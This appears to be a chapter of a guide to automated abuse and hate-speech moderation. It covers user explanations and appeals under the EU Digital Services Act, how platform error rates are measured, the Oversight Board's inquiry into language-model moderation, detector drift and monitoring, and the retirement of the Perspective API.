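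A platform can test its written reasons for a decision by changing the words they cite. If the stated reason is that a post called refugees parasites, the platform can replace "parasites" with a neutral word and run the detector again. If the post still scores as abusive, something else caused the verdict. The test is crude, since a post may break a rule in two places, but a team could run it on a few hundred removals in an afternoon. Wang and colleagues found that hiding words revealed a model's reliance on identity terms better than asking the model for an explanation.

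Users seem to find removals fairer when they get an explanation. Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019), in *Did You Suspect the Post Would Be Removed?*, surveyed 907 Reddit users shortly after their posts were removed. More than a third didn't understand why. Those who received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say they would post again. The survey can't show that the explanations caused this, because moderators may explain clear-cut removals more often.

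If explanations do make removals feel fair, unfaithful ones are dangerous. After reading a fluent paragraph about dehumanising language, the woman in Lyon could believe she had done something wrong and decide not to appeal. The safest notice sticks to facts the platform can vouch for, such as the rule, the passage and whether a person was involved. It can also include the model's interpretation of the post, as long as it labels this as an interpretation and lets the author correct it.

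### The appeal

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives a user at least six months to complain to the platform about a decision, electronically and free of charge. If the complaint shows that the decision was wrong, the platform must reverse it without undue delay. The platform must also give reasons for its answer. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, which the platform may not take "solely on the basis of automated means".

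That last requirement is weak, because a reviewer who sees the detector's score, glances at the post and presses "uphold" has arguably met it. For the appeal to be meaningful, a new reviewer should read the user's explanation before seeing the score.

The woman in Lyon also has to be able to give that explanation when she appeals. In October 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge decisions effectively (EU Reporter, 2025). It objected, among other things, that users apparently couldn't add explanations or evidence to their appeals. Without that option, she can only ask the platform to look again at the words it has already misread.

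The law also sets no deadline in days. It requires the platform to handle complaints in a "timely" way, but if a reply is restored after three weeks, the conversation is already over. *Meta Must Stop Silencing Reproductive Health Information*, from the American digital rights group EFF, describes accounts that Meta restored only after journalists took an interest or someone with a contact inside the company stepped in. The posts concerned abortion and similar subjects, not abuse, but most people whose posts an abuse detector wrongly removes also have no contact inside the company.

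People who report abuse can also appeal if the platform leaves the post up, but their position is weaker. The DSA's reporting system is for content that someone considers illegal, while people whose posts are removed can also challenge decisions based on the platform's own rules. Much of the abuse that targets want removed is legal, as Zufall and colleagues found with German tweets. For those posts, targets depend more on what the platform chooses to offer.

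Small companies (those with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets) don't have to run a formal complaints system, but they still have to give reasons for their decisions. This is reasonable for a forum with three moderators, where an email address that one of them reads can work better than a large platform's form.

### Taking the dispute outside

If the platform refuses, she can choose a dispute body that a national regulator has certified under Article 21. She doesn't have to wait for the internal complaint to finish, and she can still go to court. The body must be independent of platforms and users, and its members' pay can't depend on who wins. She pays nothing or a nominal fee. If she wins, the platform covers the body's fees and her reasonable expenses. If she loses, she doesn't have to reimburse the platform's costs unless she clearly acted in bad faith.

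The body normally has 90 days to decide, or 180 in a very complex case. It can't force the platform to obey, which is the main weakness of the arrangement. Platforms must still engage in good faith and publish the share of these decisions they carry out.

One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it accepts cases about content left up as well as content removed, so targets of abuse can use it.

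By contrast, the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but it has issued only a little over 200 decisions. Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board* reports that the board has also made more than 300 policy recommendations and that, by the board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of them wholly or in part. Chu (2026), in *The Role of Quasi-Judicial Oversight in Global Tech Platform Governance*, credits the board with greater transparency and some influence on Meta's policies. The dispute body is the realistic option for the woman in Lyon. The board is more useful to the thousands of people who will make the same kind of post after her, if it takes up a case like hers and Meta changes the rule.

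### What the published error rates mean

Platforms must also report on their decisions in aggregate. Article 15 requires yearly reports that include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated tools, along with the number of complaints and reversals. Small companies are exempt. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report every six months and break the accuracy figures down by official EU language.

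The article doesn't define accuracy. A company using the detector in the opening section could truthfully report accuracy of 99.3%, precision of 25% or recall of 67%, and most companies would choose the highest figure.

TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU from July to December 2025, and automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without prior human review. According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, 97.6% of those automated decisions were later confirmed as accurate. Even at that accuracy, automated systems would have wrongly removed about 2.5 million items in six months if both percentages apply to all 112 million.

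The total also includes advertisements and product listings, and it covers removals under every kind of rule. If hate speech made up 2% of the automated removals and 30% of those were wrong, those errors would account for only 0.6 of the 2.4 percentage points of error. The figure covers only content that TikTok acted on, so it leaves out the abuse that its systems missed. Meta's estimates that about nine in ten removals are correct have the same gaps.

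The definition of "confirmed" also matters. If a removal counts as accurate unless an appeal reverses it, the measured error rate depends on how many people appeal. The table illustrates this problem with an imaginary platform. In every row, it removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly, so the true error rate is 10%.

| Situation | Wrong removals appealed | Correct removals appealed | Reversals | Share of appeals reversed | Share of removals reversed |
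|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appealing is easy | 20 | 45 | 20 | 31% | 2.0% |
| Few users find the button | 4 | 9 | 4 | 31% | 0.4% |
| Only users sure of their case bother | 20 | 5 | 20 | 80% | 2.0% |
| Reviewers usually defer to the detector | 20 | 45 | 5 | 8% | 0.5% |

The share of appeals reversed ranges from 8% to 80%, even though the detector is equally bad in every case. The share of removals reversed is always far too low, and it is lowest for the platform that hides its appeal button. A regulator who rewarded low reversal rates would therefore reward platforms for hiding the button.

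The same caution applies to Appeals Centre Europe, which overturned more than three-quarters of the platform decisions it ruled on between November 2024 and August 2025, according to MLex's *Most content-moderation decisions were overturned by EU appeals body, report finds* (2025). That figure covers only cases brought by people who had heard of the Centre and felt strongly enough to use it. Ruling for the user whenever a platform fails to send the post would also raise the rate, and the Centre did complain that platforms cooperated inconsistently. The result suggests that platforms' own appeals leave many mistakes uncorrected, but it doesn't show that three-quarters of all removals are wrong.

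To measure its error rate, a platform has to check a random sample of removals, whether or not anyone appealed. Appeals are better for finding particular faults. If 40 people in one week say they were quoting an insult to condemn it, the team knows to fix how the detector handles quoted insults.

Since early 2026 the reports have at least shared a format. Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* explains that the largest platforms had to submit their first standardised reports by the end of February, with data by type of content, country and month. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under DSA bring enhanced clarity* notes that outsiders can now easily compare the number of decisions on, for example, cyber violence. These comparisons are useful, but a platform with twice as many removals may have twice as much abuse, a better detector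 or one that flags posts too readily.

### Britain's rules and the Santa Clara Principles

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 also requires platforms to take complaints from users whose posts they remove as illegal. Users can complain, too, if software removes or demotes a post in a way that the terms of service don't allow. But the Act doesn't create dispute bodies like the EU's, and the regulator, Ofcom, doesn't rule on individual posts, so users in Britain have fewer places to go if the platform rejects their complaint. Ofcom oversees platforms' systems and can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, compared with a maximum of 6% under the DSA.

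Before Ofcom can recommend automated detection in a code of practice, it has to consider how accurate, effective and free of bias the technology is. It can't recommend such tools for private messages. Its first codes, in December 2024, concentrated on matching known child abuse images and links. In June 2025 it proposed extending detection to other content, such as child abuse material not already known, encouragement of suicide, and fraud. It didn't list hate speech, which is sensible because detectors do badly on it in real traffic. Despite this, many platforms will use detectors for illegal hate because they have to remove it quickly once they know about it.

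Civil society groups wrote the Santa Clara Principles in 2018 as a voluntary minimum for "numbers, notice, and appeals". Facebook endorsed them in 2019 but then failed to implement them, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Facebook Oversight Board Is Making Good Decisions But Does It Matter*. Under the 2021 revision, companies should use automation to remove posts only with "sufficiently high confidence in the quality and accuracy of those processes". This is stricter than the DSA, which makes platforms report their error rates but sets no maximum, though unlike the DSA, the principles are not legally binding. In July 2026, EFF was still urging companies to commit to them.

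### The Oversight Board's inquiry

On 1 October 2026 the Oversight Board opened an inquiry into moderation by language models, prompted by the industry's move towards them, including Meta's. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) asks for public comments on six matters:

- how the models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers
- when a case should go to a person
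- how to let models weigh context without bias or invented facts
- how they perform in languages with little training data, and on images, audio and video
- what to tell users, and how to run appeals
- how to test and audit the systems

The Oversight Board's forthcoming report will offer guidance to the whole industry. The board has had early access to Meta's new system, as few outsiders have. But that access is confidential and Meta funds the board through a trust, so readers will have to accept some of its conclusions without proof unless it can publish the evidence.

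CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, told the inquiry it worries about hate that models miss. One example is an AI-generated Instagram video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, with the text "- 6 million" and a juice box emoji, used because "juice" sounds like "Jews". A model that processes only the caption has just a number and a drink emoji to classify. CyberWell also warns of abuse in usernames and audio, and of lenient treatment for accounts with large followings that repeatedly spread hate.

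In July, before the inquiry opened, EFF raised the opposite concern, that automated moderation removes too much. According to leaked documents it cites, Meta's terrorism detectors wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic content 77% of the time. Presumably this means that 77% of the Arabic posts they deleted were non-violent, since deleting 77% of all non-violent Arabic posts would have removed most of the Arabic content on the site. EFF wants people to decide all appeals promptly and lawmakers to avoid requiring automated moderation. EFF's companion piece quotes a 2025 declaration by free expression officials from the UN and three regional bodies, who warned that AI moderation can lead to "over-removal, discrimination and censorship".

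CyberWell and EFF have different fears, but both see some benefit in using models, and both complain that automated systems misread context. CyberWell accepts that models could improve explanations and leave harder cases to people. EFF accepts that models could spare moderators from reading horrific material, and points out that Meta's systems missed hate speech and deleted harmless posts.

The two groups disagree over what a platform should do when the context remains unclear. Teaching a model the juice box code would catch the Auschwitz video, but nearly everyone who posts the emoji is referring to juice. The model would also flag parents' posts about packed lunches, just as earlier detectors flagged the word "gay". Advice to "consider context" can't satisfy both groups. The board would help more by recommending separate error limits for wrong removals and missed hate in each language,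 and by stating who should check them.

### Who can check, and who has to listen

A company's internal auditors can see everything but can't make it publish what they find, while outsiders can publish but usually see much less. The EU's Digital Services Act is meant to narrow this gap for the largest platforms.

Article 34 requires these platforms to assess the risks of their services each year and before launching anything likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include illegal content, harm to free expression and discrimination, and the assessment must cover the moderation system itself. Replacing human reviewers with a language model would probably require an assessment first. Article 35 then requires platforms to take reasonable and effective measures against the risks.

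An independent auditor checks compliance at least once a year, at the platform's expense. The auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, can't charge a fee that depends on the result, and must step aside after ten years in a row. A platform that gets an opinion that isn't fully positive has a month to adopt the recommendations or justify refusing them. It must publish the audit within three months of receiving it, but may cut confidential passages. Temu and the pornography site XNXX had failed to publish any audit report by December 2025, according to KPMG's *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark* (2026).

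Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets academics request data from platforms. Researchers may apply to a national regulator if they belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interests, disclose their funding and can keep the data secure. The regulator then orders the platform to provide the data. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, and the results must be free to read. The platform has 15 days to object that access would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, but it must propose an alternative. A separate rule gives researchers, including those at nonprofits, access to data that is already public.

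| Who checks | What they can see | What follows if they find a fault |
|---|---|---|
| The platform's own staff | Everything, including scores and training data | Managers decide, and may keep it private |
| A DSA auditor | All relevant data and premises, with answers from staff | The platform must act or justify refusing |
| The European Commission | Data needed to check compliance, and explanations of how algorithms work | It can order changes and impose fines |
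| Approved researchers | The data in their request | They publish, and nobody has to act |
| The Oversight Board | What Meta agrees to show it | Meta must obey on single posts, and only respond on policy |
| Outsiders who query a service, as Hartmann and colleagues did | Its answers | They publish, and nobody has to act |

The DSA also gives internal compliance staff some protection. The head of compliance reports directly to the company's management body and cannot be dismissed without its approval. Without such a rule, someone who finds that a detector flags Arabic posts too often may depend on the person who launched it to keep their job.

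An audit under the DSA tests whether the platform has met its legal duties, not how well its detector works. A platform with a very high error rate in Maltese meets its reporting duty by publishing the figure, although an auditor could still fault its measures against the risk. Researchers' access to platform data is a more promising source of evidence about the detector itself. A team with a random sample of posts, their scores and the platform's action on each could measure recall, wrong removals and differences between groups, which neither the platforms' reports nor tests on public data can provide.

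Platforms have been slow to give researchers access even to public data. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that both Meta and TikTok had failed to provide adequate access. That December it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including failing to give researchers this access, and ordered it to submit corrective measures, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (2026). Data on removed posts and detector scores is far more sensitive, and companies have much more reason to withhold it.

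## Monitoring, updating and retiring a detector

A detector that did well in tests at launch can become less accurate even if no one changes it, because language, targets or users change over time. This is called drift, and a site will notice it only if it keeps testing.

### Why detectors decay

Everyday words can pick up hostile meanings without losing their old ones. "Snowflake", for example, is now a political insult as well as a flake of snow, so a filter that looks only at the word will either remove weather reports or miss the insult. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) lists 19 such English words, with 73 neutral and 44 derogatory senses between them. A model that uses the surrounding words can often tell the two kinds of meaning apart, but people who use these words as code may keep the context ambiguous so they can deny the hostile meaning. The list includes only words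 that have Wiktionary entries and appear in newspapers from before 1965, so it leaves out newly coined slang.

Events create new targets for abuse. In 2020, people circulated a doctored video said to show an Al Jazeera journalist naked in a jacuzzi, which led to a wave of hateful messages. *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Jin, Mu and colleagues, 2023) gives this as an example of abuse on a subject not normally connected with abuse.

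A site's users change too. If the site becomes popular in Nigeria, its detector has to handle Nigerian English, even if it was trained on American posts. Some abusive users also adapt to the filter by choosing different words when posts with certain wording keep disappearing, so a detector that works well gradually makes its own training data out of date.

### How large the measured declines are

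In an early measurement from Italy in 2020, Florio and colleagues trained two detectors of hate against immigrants on tweets from 2015 to 2017, then tested them on monthly samples from September 2018 to February 2019. Over that period, F1 fell by about 23 points for a neural language model and 28 for a simpler classifier. Drift explains only part of the decline, because the share of hateful tweets was also falling, which lowers precision by itself. Adding recent tweets to the training data helped a great deal, but just adding more data did not.

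Jin and colleagues split five datasets into training and test posts in two ways, at random and by date. They kept the share of abuse the same in every part to avoid the problem of changing prevalence. If language didn't change, the two tests should give similar results.

| Dataset | Period covered | F1, random split | F1, split by date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy's English tweets | 33 months | 83.3 | 66.3 |
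| Italian tweets on immigrants, Roma and Muslims | 26 months | 74.9 | 65.1 |
| Spanish tweets | 10 months | 73.4 | 72.7 |
| Founta and colleagues' English tweets | 10 days | 88.5 | 88.0 |
| Chinese comments on gender | 8 years | 77.5 | 76.8 |

The two largest drops came from datasets that cover more than two years, but the Chinese comments cover eight years and show almost no drop, perhaps because they are all about one subject. The 17-point drop on Waseem and Hovy's tweets probably exaggerates the effect of time, because splitting the tweets by date may also separate the dataset's few prolific authors from one another.

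A language model given only an instruction, with no training on these datasets, scored 7 points higher on the later English tweets than on the random selection. It had no old examples to overfit to, so the later tweets must have been easier for it.

*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 newer language models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60 over that period, but most of the fall came from a drop in the share of posts that were hateful, not from decay. That share can be inferred from one small model that identified no hateful posts, whose other scores imply that about half the 2017 posts were hateful but only about 29% of the 2022 ones. Given those shares, GPT-4o's recall was about 80% in both years, and its false positive rate rose from about 30% to 36%. Even with its 2017 error rates, its F1 on the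 2022 posts would have been only about 0.63. All the posts predate the end of GPT-4o's training data, so the test can't show how well it detects hate in language newer than that data.

A second experiment is more informative about new words. Di Bonaventura and colleagues replaced one word in each of 341 sentences with a recently coined word that kept the meaning. The replacement changed GPT-4o's classification of 9.4% of the sentences, and six of the 20 models had changes on more than 10%. Perspective's classification changed for only 2.9%.

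These studies show that detectors can decay, but they give no standard rate for scheduling updates, so each site has to measure its own.

### A monitoring routine

Results can change because the posts or the software have changed. A team can separate these causes by repeatedly scoring a fixed set of stored posts and having people label new, randomly chosen posts. The alarm levels in the table are only examples.

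| Check | How often | Example of an alarm | What to do first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score the same 1,000 stored posts again | Daily | More verdicts change than between two runs on the same day | Find out what changed in the software |
| Count flagged posts in each language | Daily | The share flagged rises or falls by half | Read 100 of the posts |
| Count successful appeals by rule and language | Weekly | Reversals double | Look for a common cause |
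| Have people label a random sample of all posts | Monthly | An error rate leaves the range measured at launch | Label a larger sample |
| Have people label extra random posts for each group and language | Monthly | Wrong flags reach a number set in advance | Label more posts about that group |

The labelled samples matter most, because appeals cover only the decisions that users choose to contest. Each batch should include some posts from the previous year, because annotators' standards can shift and make a detector look worse when it hasn't changed.

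An overall average can hide a serious problem for a small group. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of acceptable posts that mention Muslims, and an update doubles that to 10%. If such posts make up 1% of traffic, a random sample of 5,000 posts contains about 50 of them. The team would expect two or three wrong flags before the update and five after it, a difference that chance could easily produce. In the next table, the alarm is the lowest number of wrong flags that chance alone would reach in fewer than 5% of months.

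| Acceptable posts checked | Wrong flags expected at 5% | Wrong flags expected at 10% | Alarm | Chance of missing the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5 | 5 | 6 | 62% |
| 200 | 10 | 20 | 16 | 14% |
| 500 | 25 | 50 | 34 | Under 1% |

With 50 posts, the team would more often than not miss that posts by or about Muslims had become twice as likely to be removed by mistake. Drawing extra posts at random from those that mention Muslims is much better than waiting ten months to collect 500.

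Checking many groups also produces false alarms. A team that checks 50 posts from each of 20 groups every month has about a 54% chance of at least one false alarm that month, even if nothing has changed. The sensible first response to an alarm is to label more posts. If the problem is real, somebody on duty needs the authority to stop automatic removals, or to switch the detector off, without waiting for a meeting.

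The team should record every change to the model, threshold, policy and labelling guidelines, with the date, the reason and the results on the same posts before and after the change. If the team discovers in June that an update in March caused wrong removals, it can then find the affected posts and restore them.

### When a detector chooses its own training data

Reviewers' decisions on flagged posts provide training data without extra labelling, but they underrepresent the kinds of abuse the detector tends to miss. Suppose a site receives 1,000 abusive posts a week, 300 of which use a new coded term. The detector flags 30 of those 300 posts and 630 of the other 700. Even if reviewers label all 660 correctly, the new term appears in less than 5% of the abuse in the new training data, compared with 30% of the abuse on the site.

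If the team also assumes that unflagged posts are acceptable, retraining makes the detector worse. In the training data, 270 of the 300 abusive posts containing the new term are then labelled acceptable, so the model learns to associate the term with harmless posts. Precision among flagged posts could remain very high throughout.

Without human review, false positives also reinforce themselves, because each harmless post about being gay that the detector flags becomes another training example of "abuse". *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) demonstrates the general problem with an image classifier, whose bias grew more when it had labelled a larger share of its own training data. In a simulated recommendation system, however, *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) found that retraining could reduce bias caused by unrepresentative data.

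Human moderators' records have a similar gap. *Venire* (2024), which describes a system for sending disputed cases to a panel of moderators, points out that moderators choose which cases to decide. A test set drawn from their records omits the cases they avoided, so it can't be used to check how the model handles them.

The remedy is to label some posts regardless of their score. A random sample will contain little abuse, so the team should add posts that users reported and posts that scored just below the threshold. *CoPE* (2025), which presents a small model that applies written policies, recommends feeding moderators' corrections and users' appeals into later versions. But appeals from people who wrote the posts won't reveal abuse that the detector missed.

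### The rise and closure of Perspective

Jigsaw launched the Perspective API in 2017 as a free service that returned a toxicity score for any comment within about a tenth of a second. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and its customers included the New York Times. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that used or studied the API. Of these, 83 compared it with other detectors, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 used it to measure toxicity in online debate, 29 used it to filter training data, and 18 critiqued it.

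Researchers who relied on Perspective often didn't know exactly what it measured. Jigsaw's published definition requires a toxic comment to be rude or unreasonable and also likely to drive people away. The instructions to annotators let them apply the label if either part was true, so a rude remark that would drive nobody away could count as toxic in the training data. The service also scored only the first 501 characters of a comment, so abuse after that point had no effect on the score, and the documentation didn't mention this limit.

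Jigsaw sensibly retrained Perspective as language changed, but it didn't give the versions public numbers or announce every update. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the consequences with RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings that researchers use to test whether language models produce toxic text. Perspective scored 21,744 of the prompts as toxic in 2020, but only 11,676 in February 2023. About 10,000 prompts had moved from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 the other way. The paper describes this as a 49% fall, although these counts give 46%.

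The scores alone can't show whether the newer version of the detector was better, since it may have made fewer false positives, missed more abuse, or both. But anyone who compared a language model tested in 2020 with one tested in 2023 was comparing scores from two different versions of the detector. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the existing outputs of 37 models in HELM, a public comparison of language models. The results changed for 13 of them, and one OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd.

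Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) reports, from an interview with Jigsaw's engineering lead, that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had also used Perspective to evaluate their language models' output and reduce harmful training data. Using one detector for both jobs can hide its mistakes. If it wrongly scores harmless posts in African American English as toxic, the filter removes them and the model learns less of that variety. The detector then gives better scores to models that avoid African American English. Hartmann and colleagues argue that this amplifies errors, but acknowledge that they haven't measured the whole loop.

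Jigsaw will close the service on 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the company cites advances in AI, falling demand for a standalone tool, and a change in its own mission. It stopped handling requests for access and higher limits in February and offers no direct help with moving to another tool.

Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets to keep some record of how it behaved. They collected the scores between May and August 2026 and dated each one because there was no version number to record. The archive contains identifiers instead of the texts, so some of the texts will be impossible to recover. It also can't be used to recreate the 2019 model or score a new comment.

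They propose ten requirements for a successor:

| Requirement | What the successor should do |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Number every version of the model, data and measure |
| Validity | State what it measures and where that stops being reliable |
| Contextuality | Take account of the speaker, the target and earlier posts |
| Uncertainty | Give scores that reflect how far people agree |
| Multilinguality | Publish test results for each language |
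| Independence | Stay free of any one company's control and of the systems it grades |
| Transparency | Open its model, training data and labelling instructions to auditors |
| Legitimacy | Define toxicity with affected communities and keep their disagreements |
| Accountability | Publish outside audits and the changes made in response |
| Sustainability | Draw funding from several institutions |

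Hartmann and colleagues found no available classifier that met both of the first two requirements. Numbering versions takes little effort and would have prevented much of the confusion over benchmark scores. Funding is much harder, and their paper gives no estimate of the cost. Taking account of speakers and targets also means storing more personal data about people who already face abuse.

Outsiders could document Perspective's faults unusually well because Jigsaw published descriptions of its models, training data and tests for bias. A closed competitor may have attracted less criticism only because nobody could examine it, so Perspective's record doesn't show that publishing less is safer.

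### A prompt is part of the detector

A site that replaces Perspective with a prompted language model may get different verdicts, and two such models may also disagree with each other. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) tested several on comments from news sites. Anthropic's Haiku flagged 22% of 1.25 million comments as toxic, while a Qwen model flagged 57% of the same comments.

Once moderators notice that a harmless word has become an insult, they can add it to the prompt the same day. But Chance and Chang point out that definitions in a prompt are as static as a trained model until someone updates them. Neumann adds that writing and testing a new prompt takes time.

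Teams should test even small edits to a detector's prompt. Palla and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the same moderation policy in two forms, one with altered punctuation and one with shorter phrasing. Average accuracy was 78.9% and 79.0%, but the two prompts produced different verdicts on some of the same texts. Two detectors that are each wrong about 21% of the time could disagree on as many as 42% of posts. Comparing accuracy alone would not show how many users an edit affected, so the team should also count the changed verdicts and read a sample of them.

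Palla and colleagues propose a "prompt genealogy" that records each change and the reason for it, though they worry that documenting every minor edit would be a burden. Version-control software can record edits automatically, so testing them is more work. *Case as Judge* (2026) tries to avoid depending on the wording of a policy. Its system compares posts with earlier decisions, and a team changes the policy by relabelling those decisions, without changing the models.

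A site doesn't control everything that affects a language model's verdicts. Neumann describes a "prompt stack" in which the model developer's instructions take priority over the site's. The developer can also replace the model. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version changes in models that mark essays. Every change altered how severely the models marked; some made them harsher and others more lenient. Marking essays is a different task, but a site has no reason to assume that updates won't affect abuse detection. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found undocumented changes in the topics that language models refused to discuss.

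The site should therefore treat the model version, prompt, settings and threshold as one numbered detector. It should choose a dated model version where the supplier offers one, and repeat its tests before that version expires. It also has to keep the prompt consistent with its published rules. Neumann warns that communities may reword their rules to suit the model. If a community rewords only the prompt, the detector will apply a different definition from the published one, as Perspective did.

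### What the owner of a retiring detector owes others

Anyone who closes a detector should give the sites that use it a firm date and enough time to replace it, as Jigsaw has done. The old and new detectors should also score the same posts for a period, so that each site can label the posts on which the detectors disagree and choose a new threshold. Small forums may need help with this, especially if they chose the old service because it was free.

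The owner should also preserve what outsiders need to check past results. Hartmann and colleagues ask Jigsaw to release the model versions for each language, the annotation guidelines and the remaining data on scores, or to hand the project to a group that can maintain it. Meta set a precedent for such a handover in 2022, when it passed Dynabench, a platform for testing language models, to the nonprofit MLCommons. A censor could adapt an openly released detector, so an archive open only to individually approved researchers would be safer and would still let them investigate old errors.

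A platform that retires its own detector also has duties to users. It should keep its records of each decision until the appeal period ends, then delete personal data it no longer needs. If it knows that a fault caused posts to be wrongly removed, it should restore them and cancel any penalties against the users who wrote them, so that the old detector's mistakes don't count against those users under the new one.

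Finally, the owner should warn people who have used the detector's scores as training labels. Datasets labelled by Perspective will still be in use after 31 December, and new detectors trained on them will reproduce some of Perspective's errors. The documentation for each dataset should include when Perspective produced the labels, which threshold the researchers used and which groups' posts Perspective tended to mislabel.
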